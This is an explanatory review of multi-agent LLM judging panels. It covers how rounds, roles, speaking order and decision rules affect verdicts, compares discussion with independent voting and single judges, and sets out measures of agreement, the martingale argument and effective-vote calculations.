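# How rounds, roles and exchange order change the verdicts of multi-agent LLM judges, and how to test for it

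## What a multi-agent judging system is and what can be set in it

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. The evaluator sends the model the text, the question it answers and instructions on what counts as good, and takes the reply as a verdict. This is usually called LLM-as-a-judge. In the templates of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a pointwise prompt asks for a score for one response, say from 1 to 10. A pairwise prompt shows two responses and asks which is better. Either can include a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the facts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists listwise judging, where the model ranks several texts at once. Below, "single judge" means one model that gives its verdict alone, in one call.

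LLM judges are useful because they can score more outputs than people feasibly could. For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), researchers ran ten models on 300 patient records and needed four scores for each output, more than 10,000 in all, which no panel of doctors could feasibly supply. Strong judges also agree with people fairly well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues of over 80% agreement with human preferences. But judges make systematic errors. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists a preference for the option that comes first, for longer answers, for text from the judge's own model family and for confident assertion. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a simple remedy for the first of these, which is to run every pairwise comparison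 twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to declare a tie or ask a human if the preference flips.

Another remedy is a panel, in which several model instances all judge the same item. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed one large judge, showed less bias toward its own models and cost less than a seventh as much. Panels are now routine. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, three models from three developers grade each essay separately and the median becomes the mark, so one unusually harsh or lenient grader has little effect.

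Members of these panels vote independently, without seeing each other's judgements. Such a vote helps only to the extent that the members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on benchmarks of short inference problems (not on grading longer texts) and estimated that the nine carried about as much information as two independent voters. On one benchmark, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%.

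A system can also let its members talk to each other. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) notes that if they all run on the same model and read the same evidence, discussion cannot produce a source that none of them received. It may still bring up a detail that one member overlooked, shift the threshold for a verdict, or cancel out a random error.

### Two designs under one name

"Multi-agent debate" covers two quite different ways of judging, and the difference lies in whose opinion counts at the end.

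In a judges' discussion, the panel members read one another's judgements, may revise their own, and produce the verdict themselves. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a small version with two agents. The first agent scores two answers, and the second criticises that judgement and offers its own. The first agent then keeps or changes its scores, and its last judgement is the verdict.

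In a debate before a judge, two models argue and a separate judge decides. The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed that two agents take turns making short statements until a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They meant it for questions too hard for the human to judge directly. The usual form with a model as judge appears in a debater's prompt reproduced in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), where each debater must defend an assigned view about whether a response contains an error. Elasky and colleagues loosened this requirement by letting a critic choose whether to agree with a proposer's solution to a programming or logic problem. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect.

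The number of rounds has a different effect in each design. In a discussion among judges, another round gives each judge another chance to change its verdict, either because it is persuaded or because it gives way to the majority. If the exchange takes place before a separate judge, an extra round gives that judge more to read but doesn't change anyone's vote.

Much of the literature studies neither design. Instead, several models answer a maths problem or an exam question, read one another's answers, revise, and vote. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) distinguishes debate for oversight, where a judge uses competing arguments to check an answer, from debate for answer generation, where models revise their responses to improve a joint result. A discussion among judges works like debate for answer generation, except that it produces a verdict instead of an answer.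 Findings from question-answering panels are therefore relevant to it, but only indirectly, because there is no answer key for the quality of an essay as there is for a maths problem.

### The settings

A round is one pass in which every agent speaks once; some papers call it a turn. If the agents first judge the item without reading each other's responses, that first judgement is round 0, and a panel that stops there has taken an independent vote. A role is the part the prompt tells an agent to play, such as critic, strict judge or domain expert. Agents with different roles can use the same model, and often they differ only in their role text.

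Agents can exchange messages sequentially or simultaneously. In a sequential exchange, they speak in turn, and each sees what the others have already said in that round. In a simultaneous exchange, they all write before reading one another's messages from that round. *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes sequential exchanges with a fixed order from those with a random order. Its agents predicted where hospital patients would go after discharge and checked factual claims. Debates before a judge can also be sequential or simultaneous. Debaters take turns in the 2018 proposal and give simultaneous speeches in the work of Elasky and colleagues.

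Speaking order, meaning which agent goes first, exists only in a sequential exchange. Presentation order is the order in which the two answers, or the finished arguments, appear in a judge's prompt. Researchers can swap the answers in every comparison and still have the same agent open every discussion.

The decision rule turns the final judgements into one verdict. It may be a majority vote, an average, a forced consensus or the ruling of a separate judge. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found it unclear whether different papers mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting", and reserved "consensus" for cases where nobody disagrees. The choice of rule can reflect which errors matter more. The juries in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accept a piece of database code only if every judge approves it, a rule for settings where a wrong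 acceptance does more harm than a wrong rejection.

One complete choice of all this, together with the models and the prompts, is a configuration.

### One item under both kinds of exchange

ChatEval (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first system to vary roles, exchange and rounds together. The paper prints one of its discussions, in which three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, had to say which of two answers to a question about how best to deal with stress was better. Assistant 1 gave seven short tips, and Assistant 2 gave eight longer ones with much the same content. The table shows what each agent has available when it writes, over two rounds.

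| Who writes | Sequential exchange | Simultaneous exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, round 1 | the two answers | the two answers |
| Bob, round 1 | the answers; Alice's message | the two answers |
| Carol, round 1 | the answers; Alice's and Bob's messages | the two answers |
| Alice, round 2 | all of round 1 | all of round 1 |
| Bob, round 2 | all of round 1; Alice's second message | all of round 1 |
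| Carol, round 2 | all of round 1; Alice's and Bob's second messages | all of round 1 |

The transcript evidently comes from a sequential exchange. Alice spoke first and leaned toward Assistant 2 for its extra detail. Bob initially agreed with her, then noted that Assistant 1 was more concise and asked whether detail or concision mattered more. Carol took up that contrast and called the answers equally valuable. In the second round, Alice still leaned toward Assistant 2, Bob now found it hard to call either answer better, and Carol agreed with Bob. The panel's verdict was a tie, as was the human annotators'.

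Under simultaneous exchange, Bob could not have opened by agreeing with Alice, and Carol could not have picked up Bob's point about brevity until round 2. We can't know what they would have written instead, but the number of independent opinions would certainly change. All three agents judge unaided in the first round of a simultaneous exchange, making it a true round 0, while only Alice does so in the sequential exchange. The agents also read more in the sequential exchange. Counting every colleague's message in an agent's prompt each time it writes, the total over two rounds is twelve, compared with six in the simultaneous exchange, so "two rounds" does not mean the same amount of discussion in both.

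The other settings matter just as much for this item. If the discussion had stopped after round 1, a majority vote might well have gone to Assistant 2, since Bob initially sided with Alice. If Alice alone had the final say, as the first agent does in Ma and colleagues' design, Assistant 2 would also have won after round 2, on the same transcript.

### Measures of agreement with people

Nearly every study scores a panel by comparing it with human judgements, and four measures recur.

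Accuracy is the share of items on which the panel's verdict equals the human one. It has an obvious weakness: some matches happen by luck, and more of them when one verdict is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction can be large. The conference version of *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small model, Llama2-Chat-7B, reached 37.5% accuracy as a single judge with a kappa of −0.01, which means it did no better than chance.

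Where the judge gives scores, the Spearman correlation measures whether judge and humans put the items in the same order. Each side ranks the n items, dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, and if there are no ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and it ignores the level of the scores. The root-mean-square error does not:

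RMSE = √( Σ(sᵢ − hᵢ)² / n ),

where sᵢ is the panel's score for item i and hᵢ the human score. A panel that marks every text exactly one point too low has a perfect Spearman correlation and an RMSE of 1. This happens in practice, at least roughly: the model jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* agreed well with the doctors but was consistently stricter, and the researchers calibrated it against 300 expert scores.

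### ChatEval, 2023

In ChatEval, the judges discuss the answers with each other. All agents in a panel used the same model, either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) or GPT-4, at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. They shared one prompt template, which contained the question, the two answers and an instruction to score each answer from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The template also mentioned other referees to discuss the answers with, and ended with the discussion so far and a role description. The five roles were General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist and Scientist. The Critic, for example, had to question the judgement of others and look for fluent, clear writing. The single judge received the same prompt without the discussion history and the role.

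Chan and colleagues tried three communication strategies. One-by-one is sequential exchange in a fixed order. Simultaneous-talk is simultaneous exchange, meant to remove the influence of speaking order. Simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer adds a model that condenses each round, and the agents read the summary instead of the full messages. The agents did not have to reach a consensus. The system took the majority vote when they named a winner and the average when they gave scores.

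If someone rebuilt the system by following the one-by-one pseudo-code exactly, Alice, the first agent, would never read any of the discussion. The pseudo-code adds each message only to the histories of the speaker and the agents later in the order, and it never adds anything to the first agent's history, even its own messages. But in the printed transcript Alice thanks both colleagues for their points, so the program that produced it must have worked differently.

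The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote was treated as the correct verdict. The annotators each agreed with that majority in 68.8%, 76.3% and 70% of cases, about 72% on average, which gives an idea of how high a judge could reasonably score. The results below are for ChatGPT as the judge, with two rounds in every discussion.

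| Configuration | Agents | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 53.8% | 0.27 |
| One-by-one, identical roles | 2 | 53.8% | 0.25 |
| One-by-one, diverse roles | 2 | 60% | 0.33 |
| One-by-one, diverse roles | 3 | 60% | 0.33 |
| Simultaneous, diverse roles | 3 | 55% | 0.28 |
| Simultaneous with summarizer, diverse roles | 3 | 55% | 0.27 |

Two agents that both had the plain role of "Annotator" did no better than one judge. Two agents with different roles gained six points, and Chan and colleagues concluded that diverse roles were essential. Agents that spoke in turn scored five points higher than agents that spoke at the same time. Accuracy rose with the number of roles, peaked at 62.5% with three and four, and fell with five. More rounds brought no clear gain, and Chan and colleagues attributed this to the growing length of the text each agent had to read. With GPT-4, the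 gain from discussion was smaller, from 61.3% to 63.8%.

On 80 questions, the step from 53.8% to 60% amounts to five questions, and the gap between speaking one by one and simultaneously amounts to four. These counts alone don't show whether such gaps exceed chance. Three agents with diverse roles, speaking one by one for two rounds, scored 60% in the comparison of strategies but 62.5% in the comparison of role numbers. The role texts may have differed. If they didn't, the score differed by two questions with no change of setting.

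For the conference version of ChatEval a year later, Chan and colleagues ran the main comparison five times and added an independent vote, in which differently instructed agents judge separately and the system averages their results. With ChatGPT, the single judge scored 53.7%, the independent vote 55.5% and the discussion 60.0%, with standard deviations of about one point. Measured by kappa, though, the discussion hardly beat the independent vote, at 0.30 against 0.29. The conference version also drops the earlier 60-against-55 comparison of strategies, so it no longer supports the claim that sequential exchange is better. It reports instead that all three strategies peak at between 60.0% and 62.5%, each at its own combination of roles and rounds, and that the version with a summarizer holds up slightly better as the panel and the discussion grow.

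They also tried panels of specialists, with one agent playing the creator of Python for coding questions, and found that these panels matched or beat the others in their own field. Judging the 80 questions with GPT-4 cost $2.90 for the single judge, $8.70 for the independent vote and $12.30 for the discussion, compared with $90 for human annotators.

The gains were modest on a second test, which involved scoring replies in conversation. The average Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.544 to 0.552 for ChatGPT and from 0.658 to 0.684 for GPT-4, but ChatGPT's correlation fell on two of the four qualities rated, naturalness and coherence. A later survey, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), reports a larger improvement for ChatEval, roughly 10–16% over single-agent prompting. Those percentages match Chan and colleagues' figures for their GPT-4 panel against G-EVAL, a different single-model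 method. Against ChatEval's own single judge, the GPT-4 panel's gain in Spearman correlation is about 4%.

Nobody would now choose GPT-3.5 as a judge, but the design is still in use. Ma and colleagues used its General Public and Critic roles in their experiments with newer models. The early optimism has held up less well. In the 2026 study, where a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert (all GPT-5.5 Chat) checked claims against evidence, debate helped in some cases and failed in others.

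### What the field varies, and what it leaves alone

ChatEval compared settings that most later researchers choose without comparing them. The best evidence for this is *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 151 distinct systems from 141 studies up to July 2025. Most of these systems answer questions or solve problems. Judging texts is one of seven groups of tasks, so the counts describe multi-agent debate in general, not panels of graders.

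The review sorts the design choices under participants, interaction and agreement. Among participants, 53.6% of systems give the agents different personas and 44.4% give them all the same one. In 81.5% of systems, all the agents in a debate run on the same model, and 38.4% have a judge who makes the final decision. Interaction is sequential in 42.4% of systems and simultaneous in 47.0%, while 8.0% alternate between the two, so a result from "multi-agent debate" may come from either kind of exchange. Other choices are more uniform. Agents pass on their messages word for word in 86.1% of systems, and every agent reads every other agent's messages in 72.2%. The reviewers could classify a formal rule for settling the outcome in only 97 systems. Of those, 46.4% took a majority vote, 20.6% required consensus, and 4.1% averaged numbers, as ChatEval does with scores.

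Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen such decisions in any one system, each with several possible values. They conclude that researchers settled on the common pattern by convention rather than systematic comparison, and that results from different studies are hard to compare when papers leave these choices unstated. They use ChatEval as an example of a full description. In their scheme, its three strategies differ only in the exchange, whether there is a summarizer, and how the summarizer changes who reads what. Comparisons between the strategies are interpretable because nearly everything else is the same, which is true of few pairs of systems from different papers.

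Speaking order gets the least attention, as few studies vary it and few even report it. In sequential systems, it determines whose contributions each agent reads before forming a first opinion. The review warns that early contributions can anchor later ones and push the other agents toward conformity.

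## Choosing what to compare the panel with

Whether discussion appears to help a panel can depend on the baseline. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests pairs of LLM judges that discuss their verdicts for up to three rounds on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairwise comparisons. When the small model Qwen3-4B was paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the pair finished at 89.7% accuracy, 24 points above its own first-round verdicts and 28 points above Qwen3-4B alone. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the pair did no better than its stronger member.

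### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What the panel has in addition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge, same model and prompt | more calls, a vote, any roles, discussion | Is the whole system better than one call? |
| Independent vote of the same size | discussion | Does talking add anything to voting? |
| The panel's own vote at round 0 | discussion, starting from identical first judgements | Which verdicts did talking change, and for the better? |
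| Single judge with the same number of tokens | several agents sharing the work | Is a panel a good way to spend the budget? |

A panel may beat a single judge only because it combines several votes, so comparing the two can't show whether discussion helped. An independent vote among judges with the same models and roles as the panel is a baseline that can support a claim about discussion.

Researchers can make the same test more precise by comparing the panel's final verdicts with its own first judgements, from round 0. A fresh vote differs from the panel partly by chance, because its members judge the items anew. If the discussion starts from saved first judgements, every difference comes from a verdict that somebody changed, and researchers can count the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This needs no extra calls, but the agents must make their first judgements without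 influencing each other. A separate independent vote is safer if the agents answer in sequence and see earlier answers, or if the first-round prompt announces a discussion, which may also affect how they judge.

Matching tokens, the word pieces that models read and write, is hard because the judges on a panel also read each other's messages. Suppose five judges each write 300 tokens at round 0 and again in each of two further rounds. They write 4,500 tokens in total, the same number as fifteen independent judgements of that length. But each judge also reads its four colleagues' latest messages in both later rounds, which adds 12,000 tokens of reading across the panel. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) notes that existing ways of budgeting tokens don't count this text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) equalised only the thinking tokens, on questions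 that require combining several facts, and found that a single agent matched or beat the multi-agent systems in three model families. The study didn't involve grading texts, but its result is a reason to include a token-matched comparison.

If the panel mixes different models, "the single judge" could mean its average member or its best one. On one benchmark in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy. The panel clearly beat that average but barely matched its best member. Finding the best member requires human labels, and it should be chosen on items that aren't used in the comparison; otherwise luck inflates its score.

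A debate before a judge needs other baselines, because the judge takes no part in the argument. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with a judge who sees only the answer, and with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent. In earlier work they review, debate could beat consultancy when the judge could not read the passage in question. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it, which suggests that some of the gain came from debaters quoting evidence.

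### Debate or Vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) is the most thorough test of discussion against voting. Five copies of one model answered each question independently, and their majority answer was the independent vote. The copies then went through two, three or five rounds of simultaneous exchange, reading one another's replies and revising their own, and voted again. Six of the seven benchmarks test question answering. The seventh, HH-RLHF, is a judging task in which the model picks the more helpful and less harmful of two texts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with discussion limited to two rounds in which every copy reads all the others' replies.

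| Benchmark (items) | Qwen2.5-7B: single | discussion | vote | Llama3.1-8B: single | discussion | vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, school maths (300) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
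| HellaSwag, sentence completion (300) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF, judging (300) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

On average, discussion scored higher than a single agent but lower than the vote. With Qwen, the vote led only because of the two calculation tasks. On the other five, discussion averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote scored higher on five of the seven tasks. More rounds lowered the average for both models, and a version with a central agent merging the replies did worse than a single agent. Some of the small gaps are probably noise, since the paper gives both 55.6% and 52.4% on formal logic for what appears to be the same Qwen configuration, a difference of four questions.

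In one extension, Choi and colleagues used the larger Qwen2.5-32B, and the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K while the best discussion scored 94.0%. In another, they gave the agents different professional roles. The vote still scored higher on GSM8K, but discussion scored higher on medicine, 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of about five questions.

We can learn little from the judging task. Guessing would score 50%, and both small models score close to that. Three GPT-4 agents reached 56.1% by voting, 55.8% after one round of discussion and 54.6% after three. The paper's case against discussion therefore rests on its question-answering results.

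The way a program reads the replies can reverse the result. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K with Qwen, the vote beat discussion by 94.0% to 88.7%. With the answer extractor from an earlier debate paper, discussion won by 75.3% to 67.0%, because the extractor missed many correct answers. The same problem may also affect the 24-point gain at the start of this section. In the program that Yang and colleagues used, an unreadable first-round reply counted as a vote for answer A, and an unreadable later reply left the previous verdict in place. They did not save the raw replies. If a weak model often broke the format in round 1, its first verdicts looked worse than they were, and the improvement from later, readable replies was wrongly attributed to discussion.

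### The martingale argument

To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues model what agents do when they read each other.

Each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer. Let S be the sum of its weights and p the share that lies on the correct answer. The agent gives the correct answer with probability p. (In the full model, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then an answer from those, which averages out to the same p.)

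The agent now reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of each answer it reads. If c of them are correct, its new share is

p′ = (Sp + c) / (S + n).

The only random quantity here is c. If the agents it reads have an average chance p of being right, equal to its own, the expected value of c is np. Therefore

E[p′] = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

The expected chance of being right after the round equals the chance before it, and the same holds for every later round, which makes the process a martingale. An individual discussion can still raise or lower that chance. Take five agents, two possible answers, S = 10 and p = 0.6. If all five answer correctly, p rises to 11/15, or 0.73. If all five are wrong, it falls to 6/15, or 0.4. Averaged over every possible split of the five answers, weighted by probability, p stays at 0.6.

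A majority vote of five independent agents, each right 60% of the time, is correct 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion in this example, the vote's accuracy falls to 67.5%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the five are now more likely to be wrong together because they have all read the same answers. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, one round raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 32.5%. So under the theorem, discussion leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged, but the vote's accuracy can still rise or fall a little.

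The data fit the theorem only on some tasks. Choi and colleagues describe the average agent's accuracy as essentially flat across rounds. With Qwen, it was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds on medicine, but it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. These series seem to start after the first exchange. On arithmetic, the average agent began at 54.0%, whereas a single agent scored 81.4%, so the biggest change may have come before the series begins. Where accuracy falls like this, discussion does harm that a martingale does not explain.

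The argument also applies only to identical agents who all read each other. If each reads only some of the others, as in a ring, an agent's expected share can drift. If the agents differ in ability, reading each other tends to help the weaker ones and hurt the stronger ones. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds that the theorem needs a finite list of answers and does not carry over to a continuous measure of quality. A choice between two texts meets that condition. There is a simpler parallel for panels that average their scores. If judges who gave 4, 6 and 8 each move halfway to the mean, they end at 5, 6 and 7, and the average is still 6.

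The condition most open to doubt is that agents only count answers, since a judge may also change its verdict because another judge pointed out a factual error. The model is therefore most useful as a null hypothesis, which is how *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses it. Under the same protocol, Qwen2.5-3B gained little over the majority vote, as the model predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B showed a gain that persisted across rounds. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the theorem alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues, from the same year, that interaction can improve on the majority vote under other assumptions.

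### Diversity and confidence

Choi and colleagues tried to steer the discussion towards correct answers. When they stopped agents from changing a correct answer, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the correct answer. One practical variant told agents to keep an answer that matched the majority, and another told them to adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary discussion, but their best average, about 76%, did not beat the independent vote's 76.9%.

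The main reply, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), proposes two remedies that affect the model differently. The first increases diversity at the start by drawing ten answers instead of five and keeping the five that include the most distinct ones. This leaves the martingale intact but raises the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer, from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama3.1-8B.

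Sharing confidence breaks the martingale. Each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others add that number, instead of 1, to the weight they give its answer. Suppose agents are right 60% of the time and report 8 when right and 4 when wrong. Correct answers then receive 75% of the total confidence (4.8 of 6.4 points per agent, on average). Reading the answers therefore pulls the share of weight that agents give the correct one from 60% up towards 75%. This only requires confidence to be higher, on average, for correct answers. The proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so the result is best read as an approximation. Because untrained models tend to be confident even when wrong, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the agents to report confidence accurately and to use each other's reported confidence.

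The combination beat a plain vote of five in all eight benchmark columns for both models. The smallest gain was 0.2 points, for Llama on HellaSwag and on the full MMLU exam set, and the largest was 7.1 points, for Qwen on formal logic. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that the training did not include, Llama rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. For Qwen, five rounds of ordinary discussion scored below the vote in five of the eight columns.

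This shows that a trained system can beat an untrained vote of five. It is less clear whether discussion caused the improvement, since the vote had neither the five extra answers nor the training. Fair comparisons would be a vote of ten and a confidence-weighted vote by the trained agents, but the paper reports neither. The panel's own round 0 would be a poor substitute, because selecting for distinct answers deliberately brings in rare ones, which weakens the first vote. During training, agents learned to ignore each other and simply state an answer, until the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree". The correlations between initial diversity and the gain from ordinary discussion are tiny (0.07 and 0.02), though statistically significant over 26,624 cases.

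*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result in a different way. It shows that expected accuracy rises if training pushes each agent's private critique of the discussion towards the truth. These results all concern questions with an answer key. A panel of graders can use the idea only if its members are more confident when they agree with people, which is easy to check on labelled items.

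### Why votes add less than expected

The independent vote is a strong baseline, but it improves accuracy only when the judges make mistakes on different items. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of items. If each of five copies independently has a 70% chance of being right on every item, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. But if all five copies always miss the same 30% of items, the vote is still right only 70% of the time.

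The effective number of votes measures where a panel lies between these extremes. Suppose n judges have errors of equal variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of independent judges would reach the same variance with

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members. For nine judges with r = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, and 9/4.13 = 2.18. Five judges with the same r are worth 1.95 votes. However many judges join, the number can't exceed 1/r, here 2.56.

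Those figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, and an error is a verdict that differs from the majority of 100 human annotators. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, uses this definition for 21 judge configurations. Other papers use the same formula or symbol but define r differently. Yang and colleagues sampled one judge repeatedly and estimated how strongly its errors cluster on the same items. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a company's paper about its own product, Dooskin (2026) had models predict which of two web pages would win a real test with customers, and correlated their votes rather than their errors.

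| Study | Votes | r measures | r | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 models | shared errors, by pairs | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | shared errors, by pairs | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 samples of one Qwen3 judge | errors clustering by item | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Dooskin | 16 votes | votes clustering by item | 0.34–0.51 | 1.9–2.6 |

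Yang and colleagues do not calculate effective votes; the figure in the table comes from putting their r into the formula. Dooskin's numbers are not comparable with the rest. Sixteen excellent judges would agree on nearly every item because they are right, and a correlation of their votes would treat that agreement as redundancy.

The effective number of votes does not predict accuracy by itself either. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* are worth 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperforms every member. The nine judges are worth about two votes, and their panel scored below its best member by 6.5 points on one inference benchmark, 2.5 on another, and 2.8 on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses. On the main benchmark, a simulation with independent votes predicted 94% accuracy, but the panel's actual accuracy was 72%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000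 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their votes were independent.

Obvious remedies did little. Judges from different families shared only slightly fewer errors than judges from the same family, 0.39 against 0.44. (In *SynthAVE* the difference was larger, 0.34 against 0.53, so changing the family helped more than changing the prompt.) Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the nine judges' errors more alike. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or with a standard statistical model of annotator errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges.

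The audit by Yang and colleagues shows how this affects larger juries. On LLMBar, juries of one, three and five samples from Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. A single sample is right less than half the time, so adding independent voters of the same quality would lower the score, to about 43% with five. The results across all their single-model juries on LLMBar are more convincing. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points, and those that used the measured correlation were off by 0.8.

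Dooskin shows, in a small sample, that a panel's unanimous verdicts can be repeatable without being accurate. On tests held out for a final check, 31 unanimous verdicts overlapped with an earlier run, and all 31 came out the same. Yet the kappa between the unanimous verdicts and the real outcomes was −0.10, slightly below chance agreement.

### Building a fair baseline

1. Name the claim first. "Discussion improves our panel" calls for an independent vote. "Our panel is worth its cost" also calls for a single judge with the same token budget and for the best single model available.
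2. Write one judging prompt, with the same criteria, scale and answer format, and give it to every arm of the comparison. The panel's prompt should add only the discussion and any roles, and the independent voters should have those roles too. Uneven wording can produce a difference by itself, a problem in one study of strict and lenient judges whose single-judge prompts did not match.
3. Collect and save the first judgements before any agent knows what the others think. Score their vote with the same decision rule and tie-break as the final verdict, then start the discussion from the saved judgements.
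4. Run the single judge several times and report its average. If the panel mixes models, report the best member as well, chosen on separate items.
5. Count the tokens that each arm reads as well as those it writes. Spend the single judge's surplus on longer reasoning, and the vote's surplus on more voters.
6. Tune every arm equally. If the researchers try ten prompts for the panel, they should try ten for the single judge and the vote, on the same development items, and then freeze all of them before the test. Training or extra sampling counts as tuning.
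7. Use one parser throughout, save the raw replies, and report how many it could not read and what the program did with them.
8. Calculate r from the errors at round 0. If it is close to 1, more copies of the same judge will add almost nothing, and a different model is a better use of the next call.

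## Setting the number of rounds

In most of the experiments below, the first round of discussion after the panel's initial judgements has most of the effect that discussion has on the verdicts, whether it makes them better or worse.

### What another round can do

Another round can bring in evidence that some judges overlooked, but this supply runs out quickly, because second-round arguments contain little that is new.

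Agents can also correct their own mistakes without seeing each other's answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers with the reasoning. When alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers, and their accuracy on these questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. It reached 45.9% when they saw the others' answers and reasoning, so more than half of the apparent gain from discussion came from a second attempt. Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when alone. On the same exam set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

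Agents also conform to one another during a round. When the GPT-4o agents saw only the other agents' answers, without reasons, they switched to one of those answers in 29% of the cases where they kept their own when alone. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the four other agents were right. An agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct agent among the others, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

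Agents often switch answers before reasoning about what they read. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) made agents answer immediately after reading a colleague's message, before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answer changes in debate already appeared in this forced answer, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered without a message. Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern, though the difference was smaller for Llama. A quick switch can still be reasonable, since a good argument can persuade on first reading. But an agent may have already decided to change its verdict by the time it writes its explanation.

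Sometimes agents rarely change their answers. Qian tested newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions. Paired agents switched options in only 4–5% of turns, and in every setup the last choice matched the first in over 92% of comparisons. These questions have no right answer, so there were no factual errors to correct, but a panel of graders that behaves this way will gain little from extra rounds.

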